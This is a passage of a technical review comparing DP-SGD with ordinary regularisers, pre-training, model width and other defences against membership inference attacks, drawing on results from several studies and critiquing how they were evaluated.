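A network that has learned little from its training data leaks little about it, whether DP-SGD or an ordinary regulariser limited the learning. On CIFAR-10, the strongest L2 penalty that Khalil and colleagues tested gave 59.7% accuracy and a membership inference advantage of 0.008, while their DP-SGD model gave 59.6% and 0.005. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues found that 75% dropout gave 48.0% accuracy and an advantage of 0.132, while DP-SGD at ε ≈ 483 gave 49.9% and 0.10.

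This fits the idea that DP-SGD acts as a regulariser. When models trained with DP-SGD and with ordinary regularisers reach the same accuracy, simple attacks work about equally well on both. Ordinary regularisers do better overall because a developer can weaken them until the model is accurate, and these studies give few examples of DP-SGD at settings mild enough to match that accuracy.

L2 penalties also reduce accuracy substantially when they are the only defence. *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* (2025) describes an attack for someone who has no data from the target record's class. Increasing the L2 penalty on an image classifier lowered test accuracy from 76% to 65% and then to 55%, and the paper concludes that a penalty strong enough to protect against the attack is impractical. Training from scratch with DP-SGD at ε = 1, 4 and 16 did stop the attack, but the paper rejects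 this defence too because it lowers accuracy.

### Networks with pre-trained features

The gap between DP-SGD and ordinary regularisers almost closes when the network has already been trained on images. In the last column of the first results table, DP-SGD at ε ≈ 483 had 83.8% accuracy and a membership inference advantage of 0.128. Dropout with an L2 penalty had 84.3% and 0.132, and 50% dropout alone had 84.1% and 0.120. These differences are too small to separate the methods.

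Pre-training helps DP-SGD for two reasons. The developer trains far fewer parameters, so the total length of the noise vector is smaller. The model also has to learn less from the private records, only which combinations of existing features go with which class. Even at ε = 1, DP-SGD reached 79.1% accuracy with pre-trained features, compared with 37.8% from scratch.

Liu and colleagues found something similar on CIFAR-10 with their pre-trained ResNet50. At ε = 3, DP-SGD reached about 86% accuracy, and a simple attack did no better than guessing. The guarantee at ε = 3 allows an attack advantage of about 0.9, so it is too weak to explain the attack's failure. Over the whole run, however, other training methods gave better combinations of accuracy and leakage than DP-SGD.

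### Noise compared with stopping early

Liu and colleagues tested the noise most directly, in experiments on CIFAR-100. They trained on 25,000 images for 15 passes through the data and repeated every experiment ten times. After each pass, they saved the model and measured its accuracy and the attack's error rate. Each run therefore gives 15 points on a graph of accuracy against leakage, one for each pass after which a developer could have stopped training.

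This makes a difference to the conclusion. Suppose a noise-free run has 66% accuracy and an advantage of 0.03 after five passes, and 70% and 0.08 after fifteen. A noisy run ends at 65% and 0.05. Someone who compares only the final models will say that noise bought some privacy at the price of five points of accuracy. But the developer could have stopped the noise-free run after five passes and had a model that was better on both counts. (The numbers are invented.)

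Liu and colleagues first tuned the clipping norm and learning rate, and a clipping norm of C = 1 worked best. They then tried noise multipliers from 0 to 0.05. More noise reduced both the final model's leakage and its accuracy. But for almost every model trained with noise, stopping the DP-SGD run without noise (σ = 0) at some point gave a model at least as good on both measures.

The proven ε was about 7,000 at σ = 0.05 and about 186,000 at σ = 0.01, too large for a meaningful privacy guarantee, so the experiment tested only regularisation. The noise did regularise the model, but early stopping achieved the same effect more efficiently.

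They also compared three other regularisers: a stronger L2 penalty, dropout of 60% before the last layer, and sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). SAM looks for parameters whose neighbours also have a low loss. At each step it does the following:

1. Find the point within a small distance of the current parameters (0.05 in these experiments) where the loss on the batch is approximately highest.
2. Compute the gradient at that point.
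3. Use that gradient to update the original parameters.

This rule gives a high loss to a model that fits the training data only at one precise setting of its parameters, so training moves towards flatter regions of the loss surface.

At the end of training, SAM leaked more than the L2 penalty, dropout or ordinary training. But it leaked less than the others at any given accuracy reached during the run, so its advantage depends on when training stops.

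SAM learned so fast that all its models were more accurate and leaked more than those trained with DP-SGD, so the two methods could not be compared at similar accuracy or leakage. Liu and colleagues therefore clipped SAM's gradients too, at C = 1. Clipped SAM clearly beat DP-SGD without noise, and adding noise with σ = 0.1 to SAM made it worse. Because clipping is half of DP-SGD, these results are evidence against the noise more than against private training as a whole.

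Their small batches put noise at a disadvantage. Each batch had 32 images and a ResNet50 has about 24 million parameters, so at σ = 0.05 the noise is more than seven times the maximum length of the batch's average clipped gradient. With a batch of 4,096, it would be about 6% of that length. The noise would hide a single record's gradient equally well but disturb training far less, so their conclusion about noise might be different.

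*Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting* (2025) describes attacks on a network trained on electricity data, whose normal training included early stopping. When the network was trained with DP-SGD as well, using C = 10, batches of 1,024 and noise multipliers up to 1, the attacks weakened further as the noise increased, but the forecasts got steadily worse. Early stopping had therefore not removed all the leakage that DP-SGD could remove. The experiment doesn't show whether stopping even earlier would have given the same protection with less loss of accuracy.

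### Regularisers tuned for accuracy

Developers normally set dropout and L2 penalties to get the best accuracy on new data, and those settings protect much less than one might expect from the tables above. When Kaya and colleagues chose the most accurate setting of each of their eight regularisers, the advantage of the loss threshold attack fell by an average of only 40% on Fashion-MNIST, 22% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100. Similarly, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had almost the same accuracy with 25% and 50% dropout, but the advantage was 0.596 with 25% dropout and 0.227 with 50%.

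Some settings increased leakage under one of the two attacks. On CIFAR-10, an L2 penalty that improved accuracy by 1% lowered the loss threshold attack's advantage by 17% but raised the trained classifier's by 36%. Label smoothing had the same effect on CIFAR-100, where the trained classifier's advantage rose by 59%. A developer who ran only the loss threshold attack would have thought that both changes improved privacy.

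Neither ordinary regularisers nor DP-SGD at a large ε gives useful protection against membership inference by default, so a developer has to tune either one against an attack, without a proof that the tuning worked.

### DP-SGD at its worst

Several of these studies used DP-SGD models that performed well below what the method can achieve. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues used a batch size of 100 and a clipping norm of 2.5, with a network designed for ordinary training, and got 44.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8. Their own literature survey lists three earlier results at about the same ε, with accuracies between 66% and 73%. The networks differ, but a shortfall of more than 20 points suggests that much of the loss came from their set-up.

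Lomurno and Matteucci tuned the learning rate for DP-SGD. They kept the batch size at 200, trained for the number of epochs that suited the undefended network, and adjusted the noise to reach their target ε. This keeps the comparison simple, but the best number of epochs for ordinary training may not be the best for a method that adds noise at every step.

Khalil and colleagues tested one value of ε per dataset, and both values were small enough to require a lot of noise. Their tables therefore include three strengths of L2 penalty but only one strength of DP-SGD. Brännvall's experiments, described earlier, suggest that DP-SGD with less noise could be more accurate, since a little noise lowered accuracy on Purchase100 by only about three points.

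The omission matters because ordinary regularisers give no privacy guarantee. In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) argue that defences without a guarantee should be compared with DP-SGD that uses little enough noise to be accurate. Their own tuned version reached at least 88% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They list weak DP-SGD baselines among the common pitfalls in this kind of research, along with weak attacks and measures that average over all records.

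The five studies are therefore good evidence that a developer who simply swaps ordinary training for DP-SGD will do worse than one who adds dropout and an L2 penalty. They are much weaker evidence about carefully tuned DP-SGD with very little noise.

### What the attacks could miss

Some of the measurements of advantage are too crude to rank the defences. In the DP-SGD results of Blanco-Justicia and colleagues, the advantage hardly changes with ε. For models trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, it was 0.10 at ε ≈ 483 and 0.12 at ε = 0.11, although the second setting used a noise multiplier 60 times as large. On MNIST it was 0.188 and 0.201.

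At ε = 0.11 the guarantee limits the average advantage over all records to about 0.06, or 0.11 if the accountant's ε refers to adding or removing a record. The reported figures are higher, so they probably reflect something other than leakage. The likely cause is that each is the best result from many attacks on many groups. Even if every attack is no better than guessing, the highest score on a small group will be above chance, and any real difference between the training and test sets adds to this. The lowest advantage the method can register is then about 0.1, so the regularised model's 0.099 and the private models' 0.09 to 0.15 don't show which of them leaks less.

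The attacks also used the same threshold for easy and hard records. In their re-evaluation of LiRA, Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues show how much leakage this can hide. They ran a single-threshold attack and LiRA, with 256 shadow models, on CIFAR-10 networks. The regularised version had more varied image augmentation, 10% dropout and a larger L2 penalty.

| CIFAR-10 network | Test accuracy | TPR at 0.1% FPR, single threshold | TPR at 0.1% FPR, LiRA |
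|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6% | 0.10% | 10.3% |
| Regularised | 94.1% | 0.11% | 2.7% |
| Regularised and pre-trained | 97.0% | 0.11% | 0.5% |

The single-threshold attack would have made all three networks look safe at this false positive rate. LiRA found 100 times as many members of the first network as guessing would, and 27 times as many of the second.

The table also gives the best support for regularisers in this literature, because leakage to a strong attack fell by almost three quarters while accuracy rose slightly. On a Purchase100 network, similar changes cut LiRA's true positive rate from 4.5% to 0.8%, and accuracy fell from 94.9% to 93.2%. Loose clipping without noise had a similar-sized effect in Chen and Pattabiraman's Purchase100 experiments. The networks and training sets differ, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't suggest that either method is much better.

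Brännvall found that LiRA is not always the strongest attack on private models. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) reports that LiRA's performance fell nearly to random guessing against a network trained with DP-SGD, and attributes this to LiRA adapting poorly to the noise.

Kaya and colleagues looked for leakage that existing attacks miss. They took images on which the model was not confident and gradually changed the pixels to lower the loss, until the model was as confident as on a typical training image. They then compared how much the training images and the test images had to change. If the model retains no information about its training images, the two amounts should be about the same.

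On the undefended CIFAR-10 network, training images had to move a 55% shorter distance than test images. Distillation cut the loss threshold attack's advantage from 0.358 to 0.054 but left a 22% difference in distance. With random cropping, the advantage was 0.022 and the difference was 4%. Two defences can therefore work almost equally well against a simple attack and still leave quite different gaps in distance between training and test images.

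DP-SGD with a weak guarantee had the same problem. On Fashion-MNIST, with σ from 0.25 to 1 (ε from about 200 down to 2), the loss threshold attack had an advantage of about 0.01, yet a large difference in distance remained. That difference shrank only when σ was at least 2.5 and ε was below 2, while the attack's advantage hardly changed. Kaya and colleagues didn't turn the distance into a working attack, but it is a reason to doubt that private training at a very large ε removes everything a better attacker could use.

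## When accuracy survives and when it does not

In the experiments so far, private training has reduced accuracy by anywhere from less than one percentage point to most of the model's accuracy. The loss depends mainly on how much the non-private model overfitted, whether training started from a pre-trained network, how large the network was, and how many records it was trained on.

### An overfitted baseline

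A model that overfits badly enough ends up less accurate on new data than it was earlier in training. In that case, anything that slows training, including DP-SGD, can make the final model more accurate.

Mivule (2026) reports a case of this in *LLM-CEG* with DistilGPT-2, a small language model with 82 million parameters. Mivule fine-tuned it for ten passes on 300 made-up patient records, written as short sentences that gave, for example, a patient's name, age, diagnosis and medicine. One run used ordinary training, and three used DP-SGD with a clipping norm of 1. Mivule then measured each model's perplexity on 50 general, non-medical sentences. A perplexity of 120 means the model predicts each token (a word or part of a word) about as well as someone choosing evenly among 120 options, so lower is better.

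| Training | Final training loss | Attack AUC | Perplexity on general text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.15 | 0.876 | 179.9 |
| DP-SGD, ε = 8 | 1.04 | 0.515 | 119.6 |
| DP-SGD, ε = 2 | 2.79 | 0.516 | 121.3 |
| DP-SGD, ε = 0.5 | 6.08 | 0.513 | 122.0 |

Private training lowered perplexity by a third and reduced a loss-based attack almost to guessing. Mivule also reports that the attack was about 60% accurate against the private models, and counts the ten points above 50% as remaining leakage. But 300 of the 500 records tested were members, so always answering "member" would also be right 60% of the time.

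The improvement is only on general text. The private models did much worse than the ordinary model on the patient sentences, which were the purpose of the fine-tuning. The ordinary model's loss was 0.30 higher on new patient sentences than on its training sentences, so its loss on new ones was roughly 0.45 if Mivule measured both losses in the same way. All three private models had a higher loss than that even on the sentences they trained on.

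Early stopping might well have done the same for the baseline. The ordinary model's loss averaged 1.00 over the first pass and 0.29 over the second, so it had learned most of what there was to learn by then, and the other eight passes mainly helped it to memorise. The private model at ε = 8 took ten passes to reach the loss that the ordinary model had in its first. It learned the most about the patients of the three private models, but it also had the lowest perplexity on general text, so learning that much evidently did not harm its general abilities.

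Mivule reports neither an early-stopped baseline nor the perplexity of DistilGPT-2 before fine-tuning. If the original model also scored about 120, private training only preserved the model's existing performance. The private runs also kept the model's token embeddings frozen, and Mivule doesn't mention doing this for the baseline. Freezing them could by itself have protected some general ability. The experiment therefore shows that DP-SGD can prevent the damage done by overfitting, but not that a developer needs DP-SGD to prevent it.

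Reducing overfitting can improve accuracy without reducing leakage. In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) trained networks on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images. Adding copies of each image, shifted by up to five pixels, raised test accuracy from 49.7% to 58.7% and narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy. Attacks based on the network's confidence got weaker, but an attack that queried the network with the same shifted copies got stronger, because the network had learned to recognise each training image in all its positions.

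### Pre-trained features

Pre-training lets a developer freeze most of the network and train only a few parameters on the private records, which shortens the noise vector. For example, a last layer connecting 500 features to ten classes has about 5,000 parameters, compared with a million in a small network trained from scratch, so its noise vector would be about 14 times shorter.

Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested this on the same 2,500 images, with attacks that use only the predicted class. One attack measures how much an image has to change before the predicted class changes, since predictions for training images tend to be more stable. Networks trained from scratch with DP-SGD matched the accuracy of undefended ones only when ε was above 100. The gap attack was still at least 60% accurate against networks trained with most other regularisers. Only DP-SGD and a very strong L2 penalty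 consistently weakened the attacks, and both made the networks underfit.

They then pre-trained a network on CIFAR-100, where it reached 51.6% accuracy, and adapted it to the CIFAR-10 images. Retraining only the last layer left every attack no better than the gap attack, while retraining the whole network gave higher accuracy and more leakage. Combining pre-training with DP-SGD gave the best trade-off of the methods they tried, with very little loss of accuracy. Without a pre-trained network, dropout was the better choice.

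This agrees with the later CIFAR-10 comparison by Blanco-Justicia and colleagues, in which DP-SGD matched dropout once the features were pre-trained. But CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs from the same collection, so features learned on one should suit the other well. A hospital adapting a network from public photographs to medical scans may gain less from pre-training.

Newer results with language models are similar. Noor and colleagues found that per-record clipping did little or no harm to the accuracy of the four models they fine-tuned, though they added no noise. Mivule's models kept their general abilities under noise but had trouble learning the new material. Pre-training therefore helps more when fine-tuning only adjusts what a model can already do than when the private records contain much that is new.

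The guarantee from private fine-tuning doesn't cover the pre-training data. A model may have memorised personal details from the web before private fine-tuning starts, and fine-tuning doesn't erase them. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) make this point in *VaultGemma*, which describes a language model that Google trained with DP-SGD from the beginning. They warn that calling a model "private" when only its fine-tuning was private gives a false sense of security, especially if the developer publishes its parameters. This matters for most language models, but not when the pre-training data is harmless, such as photographs of animals.

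### Wider networks

Tan, LeJeune and colleagues (2023) found in *A Blessing of Dimensionality in Membership Inference through Regularization* that whether a larger network does worse on accuracy and privacy depends on how the developer regularises it. A larger network might be expected to do worse on both because it has more parameters for the noise to disturb and more capacity to memorise.

They first trained image, shopping and translation models of different widths, and stopped each when it was most accurate on held-out data. Wider networks were more accurate and usually easier to attack. When they stopped the wider networks earlier, so that all widths leaked equally, the wider networks were still more accurate, and they leaked less when accuracy was held constant instead. They attribute this to wide networks learning the general structure of the data faster than they memorise individual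 records, so that a network stopped early has learned much of the structure but memorised few records.

For logistic regression, they worked out what training on a record does to the model's score for it. Let v be the record's score under a model trained on all the other records. With a large amount of data, its score z under a model that trained on it as well behaves like the solution of

z = v + γ(y − p(z))

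where y is the label (0 or 1), p(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the predicted probability of label 1, and γ depends on the data, the number of parameters and the L2 penalty. Suppose v is 0, so that the model without the record gives it a probability of 50%, and the true label is 1. If γ is 2, training on the record raises z to about 0.675 and the probability to 66%. If γ is 0.5, the probability rises only to 56%. The attacker exploits this shift, so a smaller γ means less leakage.

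Tan and colleagues prove that with a fixed L2 penalty, a simple loss threshold attack becomes perfect as the number of parameters per record grows without limit. Their calculations also show that a larger model with a suitably tuned penalty can be more accurate and less vulnerable to membership inference than a smaller one.

These results are for early stopping and L2 penalties, but Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment with DP-SGD and again found that wider networks had the better trade-off between test error and membership advantage. They trained ResNet18 networks of several widths on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images for 200 passes, with a clipping norm of 1. For each width they tried 19 values of ε from 1 to 100 and six learning rates, and trained five networks at each setting. They kept only the settings that no other setting beat on both measures.

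A wider network receives more noise in total, so the noise formula alone would not predict this. But the noise in any single direction stays the same size, and the extra width evidently made the useful patterns easier to learn. They also cite two 2022 studies in which larger language models were more accurate than smaller ones after private fine-tuning at the same ε. The evidence on leakage is limited, because they attacked the DP-SGD networks only with a single loss threshold for all records, which can miss leakage that LiRA finds.

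### The amount of data

McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion about model size. They trained BERT models, which learn by filling in masked words, with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters and 18 levels of noise. From these runs they estimated that, for a given amount of computation, the best model is typically at least ten times smaller with differential privacy than without it.

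Tan and colleagues trained every network for 200 passes, so the wider ones used more computation. McKenna and colleagues instead fixed the total computation, which is proportional to the number of parameters times the batch size times the number of steps. A model ten times as large then has to use, for example, batches a tenth as large. At the same noise multiplier, the noise vector in the averaged gradient becomes about 32 times as long, because the smaller batch multiplies its length by 10 and the extra parameters multiply it by √10. A smaller batch allows a somewhat smaller noise multiplier at the same ε, but this recovers only part of the loss. A wider network is therefore an advantage only if the developer can also increase the computation.

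More computation cannot always make up for a lack of data, however. McKenna and colleagues found that adding computation sometimes hardly lowers the loss unless the developer also accepts a larger ε or finds more records. With ten times as many records and the same batch size, each record takes part in a tenth as many steps, so the developer can reach the same ε with less noise. But a hospital, for example, has only as many records as its patients supply.

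VaultGemma is an example of private training with a very large dataset. The model has a billion parameters, and its training set had 13 trillion tokens, enough for about 13 billion sequences of 1,024 tokens. Google trained it for 100,000 steps with a noise multiplier of 0.61 and batches of about 518,000 sequences. If training drew on the whole set, each sequence appeared in about four batches on average. The norm of the noise in the averaged gradient was only about 4% of the clipping norm, the largest norm that an average of clipped gradients can have. With a batch of 256 and the same multiplier, it would have been about 76 times the clipping norm.

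Even so, the model is much less capable than an ordinary one of the same size. The table compares its test scores with those of Gemma 3 1B, which Google trained without differential privacy, and GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. The tests cover easy science questions (ARC-E), plausible endings to short descriptions (HellaSwag), social situations (SIQA) and general knowledge (TriviaQA).

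| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA | 46.2 | 49.3 | – |
| TriviaQA | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from five years earlier. The largest loss was on TriviaQA, where the score fell by more than 28 points. This would be expected if clipping and noise hide facts that appear in only a few documents, though no experiment isolated this effect. Some of the difference may also come from VaultGemma's shorter sequences and its use of Gemma 2's data and older training recipe.

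VaultGemma's guarantee, ε = 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, is much stronger than those in most of the experiments above. Google tested for memorisation by giving each model the first 50 tokens of about a million passages from the training data and checking whether it produced the next 50. A passage counted as memorised if the model's continuation differed from the original by at most 10%. Every Gemma model trained without privacy had memorised some passages, with lower rates in newer models, but Google detected none in VaultGemma.

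This is good evidence against copying, but it doesn't measure membership inference. An attacker can often tell that a model trained on a passage without being able to make the model reproduce it. The training mixture could also include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each repeat as a separate record. For a document that appears seven times, ε could be as high as 14, which guarantees practically no privacy.

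VaultGemma's lower scores also suggest that DP-SGD has little regularising benefit when data is plentiful. McKenna and colleagues could use the training loss to estimate the loss on new text because their runs made less than one full pass through the data. A model trained this way has no train-test gap on average, so clipping and noise have no overfitting to reduce and can only remove useful detail. When data is scarce, an ordinary model overfits and has more to gain from regularisation, but the noise is also larger relative to what the records have in common. Pre-training is the main way to reduce this problem, because a pre-trained model can learn from a small dataset without much training.

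### When the attack and the model both get worse

In the other outcome, membership inference gets weaker because the model gets worse. The forecasting experiment in *Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting* is a mild example. Its network predicts the next 20 hours of a household's electricity use from the previous 100. The attacker trains a second neural network to recognise members, using the forecasts of shadow models. The table gives the share of members this attack found at a 0.1% false positive rate, and the forecaster's average error.

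| Training | Members found | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.12% | 0.089 |
| C = 10, no noise | 5.69% | 0.092 |
| C = 10, σ = 0.2 | 5.71% | 0.094 |
| C = 10, σ = 0.8 | 4.91% | 0.098 |
| C = 10, σ = 1 | 3.26% | 0.105 |

Clipping alone reduced leakage by a fifth and raised the error by about 4%. Adding a little noise raised the error again without reducing leakage further. At σ = 1, leakage was less than half its original level and the error was 19% higher. The ordinary network had already used early stopping, so DP-SGD had little overfitting left to reduce, and there was no pre-training to limit the accuracy lost to noise.

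The experiment also gives little evidence about how well DP-SGD protects a whole household, because it tested DP-SGD only against attacks on individual records. DP-SGD limits the influence of one record at a time, and each household supplied 14,881 overlapping records. Against forecasters of the same kind trained without DP-SGD, the best attack on whole households identified 73% of them with no false positives.

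Accuracy fell much further in a test with genetic data. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* describes an entry in a 2025 challenge by NIST, the US standards institute. In federated learning, several organisations (clients) train copies of a model on their own data and send the results to a central server, which combines them. The challenge networks predicted soybean seed colour from 125,767 gene variants. With so many variants and very few plants at each of the four clients, the networks were prone to overfitting.

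The attacker was the central server, helped by one dishonest client. The main attack combined the outputs of seven simple attack models with the loss. A comparison attack used only the loss, like LiRA but without shadow models. For one client with 13 member plants and 103 non-members, the table shows how many members each attack found while wrongly flagging at most one non-member. The last column gives the seed-colour model's accuracy after 50 rounds of training in a separate simulation, with different numbers of local passes per round.

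| Training | Combined attack | Loss-only attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 6 of 13 | 12 of 13 | about 93% |
| ε = 200 | 4 of 13 | 0 of 13 | 80–85% |
| ε = 10 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 | 16–47% |

At ε = 200 the model lost 8 to 13 points of accuracy. It would have seemed safe to anyone who ran only the loss-based attack, but the combined attack still found four of the 13 members. At ε = 10 neither attack found any members, but the privacy guarantee is vacuous at that value and cannot explain this. The simulated model was often no better than guessing (25% accuracy), so there was probably little for an attacker to find.

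The numbers are rough, because one plant more or less changes the attack's success rate by nearly eight points and the accuracy comes from simulated models rather than the ones under attack. The private networks in the challenge also used a different optimiser and type of normalisation, so DP-SGD may not explain the whole difference in leakage. The contrast with Mivule's language model is still useful. Both had at most a few hundred records, but DistilGPT-2 had general abilities to preserve, while the soybean networks had to learn everything from the private data.

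Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, are harder to judge. *DIME* (Do and Alabi, 2026) introduces an attack that adds noise to a candidate image and uses the model to remove it. The attack measures how close the result is to the original and estimates how widely spread the similar training images are. It beat four earlier attacks on models trained without differential privacy on five image datasets.

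They then trained a model on 1,000 face photographs for 500 passes, with and without DP-SGD. No person appeared in both the training and comparison photographs, so resemblance between pictures of the same person could not help the attacker. Against the model trained without DP-SGD, the five attacks had AUCs from 0.75 to 0.87, and the new attack found 22.4% of members at a 1% false positive rate. With DP-SGD at ε = 1, 4 and 10, every AUC was between 0.48 and 0.53, and no attack found more than 1.8% of members.

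The protection was no better at ε = 1 than at ε = 10, although under the guarantee an attacker could find at most about 2.7% of members at ε = 1 and all of them at ε = 10. Attacks on all three models were therefore already no better than guessing. Do and Alabi call DP-SGD an "effective, complete defense", but their comparison reports only attack success, not image quality.

The amount of noise suggests that image quality suffered badly. A diffusion network of this type has about 35 million parameters. Even if every batch contained all 1,000 photographs, the noise vector at σ = 1 would be almost six times as long as the longest possible average of the clipped gradients. The network may therefore have learned very little about faces, which would explain why the attacks failed. Testing whether DP-SGD did more than limit learning would require comparing this network with one trained without DP-SGD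 and stopped early enough to produce images of the same quality.

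## Whether the most exposed records are protected

Most attack results so far are averages over a whole dataset. Average attack success can be close to that of random guessing even when a few records leak almost every time. Aerni and colleagues designed their evaluation to find those records.

### One exposed record among thousands

Their "name and shame" example shows how badly an average can mislead. Imagine a training procedure that outputs 1 if one particular person's record is in the training data and 0 if it isn't, and reveals nothing else. The output is useless as a model, and anyone who sees it knows for certain whether that person was a member. Yet a standard test hardly registers the leak. The attacker has to guess at random about everybody else, so over the whole dataset

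TPR ≤ FPR + 1/n

where n is the number of records under test. With 50,000 records, the attacker finds at most 0.102% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Testing more records makes the procedure look even safer, although nothing has changed for the person it exposes. Differential privacy forbids this procedure at any ε, because adding one record takes the probability of a 1 from zero to 100%, and no finite factor can do that.

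Real datasets show a milder form of the same problem. Aerni and colleagues took 20,000 ordinary models, each trained on a random half of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They used 64 of them as LiRA's shadow models and attacked the rest. With a single threshold for all the images in a model, LiRA found about 4% of members at 0.1% FPR. They then gave each image its own threshold, set so that LiRA wrongly called it a member in at most 0.1% of the models that had not trained on it. With these thresholds, LiRA correctly identified the most exposed image as a member in 99.9% of the models that had trained on it.

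Few images were that exposed. The true positive rate across the 500 worst was 63%. The most exposed images included mislabelled ones, such as people labelled "truck", ambiguous ones, such as a bird on a car, and odd ones, such as a boat on land.

The 99.9% figure is probably a little too high. Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*, point out that models trained on random halves of one dataset share many records, so they vary less than models trained on fresh data would. This makes LiRA's bell curves for "in" and "out" models too narrow and therefore easier to tell apart. With random halves, the variance is about half what it should be.

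A rough estimate of the effect assumes that an image's two curves are equally wide. A true positive rate of 99.9% at 0.1% FPR then means that their centres are 6.2 standard deviations apart. Doubling the variance reduces the distance to 4.4 standard deviations and the true positive rate to about 90%. Some of the variation comes from randomness in training and needs no correction, so the real figure should lie between 90% and 99.9%. The same bias inflates the 4% average, so the contrast between the two figures remains.

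### Canaries as stand-ins

To measure an attack's false positive rate on a single image at 0.1%, an auditor needs thousands of models trained without that image. Few developers can afford to train that many, so Aerni and colleagues propose replacing a small part of the dataset with canaries that imitate its most exposed records, and measuring leakage only on the canaries.

In their tests, they trained every model on the same 49,500 CIFAR-10 images. The other 500 images were canaries, and each was in the training data of half of the 64 models. They attacked each model in turn, using the other 63 as shadow models. This gives 32,000 guesses, half of them about non-members, so a false positive rate of 0.1% means 16 false positives.

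Images with random wrong labels usually make good canaries, because a model that has memorised one confidently predicts the wrong label, while a model that has never seen it predicts the right one. Random labels also prevent the network from learning a pattern that the canaries share. If all 500 were photographs of boats on land, the network would learn to recognise boats on land, and none of them would be unusual any more. On undefended models, mislabelled canaries leaked almost exactly as much as the most exposed real image.

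Jälkö and colleagues object that when an auditor applies one threshold to the pooled scores of many records, the false positive rate differs from record to record, which can distort a comparison between defences. The objection also applies to canaries and is a reason to distrust small differences in the results below, though most of the differences are large.

### Five defences and a tuned DP-SGD

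Aerni and colleagues compared DP-SGD with five defences that have no privacy guarantee:

- HAMP, the defence of Chen and Pattabiraman, trains a less confident model and then hides its confidence scores.
- RelaxLoss keeps the training loss above a chosen level. When the average loss of a batch falls below that level, the next step raises it again.
- SELENA trains 25 networks on overlapping parts of the data. A final network then learns to copy, for each record, the predictions of networks that never saw it.
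- Data-free distillation trains a network on the private data, uses it to generate artificial images, and trains a second network on those images only.
- Self-supervised learning trains most of the network without labels, by teaching it to give similar features to altered copies of the same image. A simple classifier on top then learns the labels. They tested two versions, SimCLR and MoCo.

They adjusted any privacy settings these defences had to minimise leakage while keeping at least 88% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They did the same for DP-SGD, and also tuned versions of it to reach about 91% and 92%. The DP-SGD networks used several recent improvements, such as computing each image's gradient from several altered copies and keeping a running average of the parameters. Their privacy guarantees were vacuous, with ε above 3,000 at 88% accuracy and above 100 million at 91%.

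The table gives the true positive rate at 0.1% FPR, first for standard LiRA on ordinary images and then for the strongest attack on canaries chosen to suit the defence.

| Training | Test accuracy | Ordinary images | Canaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.1% | 13.4% | 100% |
| SELENA | 92.9% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
| Data-free distillation | 91.8% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| RelaxLoss | 88.6% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
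| Self-supervised (MoCo) | 88.4% | 2.0% | 65.0% |
| Self-supervised (SimCLR) | 88.1% | 5.8% | 40.6% |
| HAMP | 88.0% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| DP-SGD, 88% version | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| DP-SGD, 91% version | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
| DP-SGD, 92% version | 91.8% | 4.8% | 63.2% |

DP-SGD leaked less on canaries than all five other defences at accuracies up to 91%. SELENA and data-free distillation, which came closest in accuracy to the 91% version of DP-SGD, leaked at least 5.5 times as much as that version. HAMP leaked least of the five, but still three times as much as the 91% version and ten times as much as the 88% version.

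The five methods rank differently on ordinary images than on canaries. RelaxLoss and the 91% version of DP-SGD both have a true positive rate of 2.2% on ordinary images, but RelaxLoss leaks nearly eight times as much on canaries. Data-free distillation looks like the safest of the five on ordinary images but is the second worst on canaries.

### Why the other defences failed

Some of the leakage appeared only when Aerni and colleagues adapted the attack. For HAMP, they used an attack that relies only on predicted classes, and Modi and colleagues later reproduced it. Changing the canaries mattered more for SELENA and self-supervised learning.

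SELENA can leak a record through its near-duplicates. For each record, its final network imitates only networks that did not train on that record. But if the data contains a mislabelled photograph and a near-copy of it, some of the networks imitated on the near-copy have trained on the mislabelled photograph, and they pass on the wrong label. Mislabelled canaries alone gave a true positive rate of 13.8%, which rose to 52.7% when Aerni and colleagues added a duplicate of each one. The rate stopped near 50% because each duplicate was in the training data only half of the time. When the duplicates were always present, it reached 99.7%. They also found real near-duplicates with different labels in CIFAR-10, including a hairless cat that looks much like a small dog.

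Self-supervised learning hardly uses labels, so mislabelled images don't work as canaries for it. The canaries were instead ImageNet images, which look unlike anything in CIFAR-10. The attack measured how similar the features of two altered copies of an image were, assuming they would be more similar for images the network had trained on. The table's figures for this defence come from an attacker with direct access to the feature network. An attacker who could only query the finished classifier would find less.

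### How far the comparison goes

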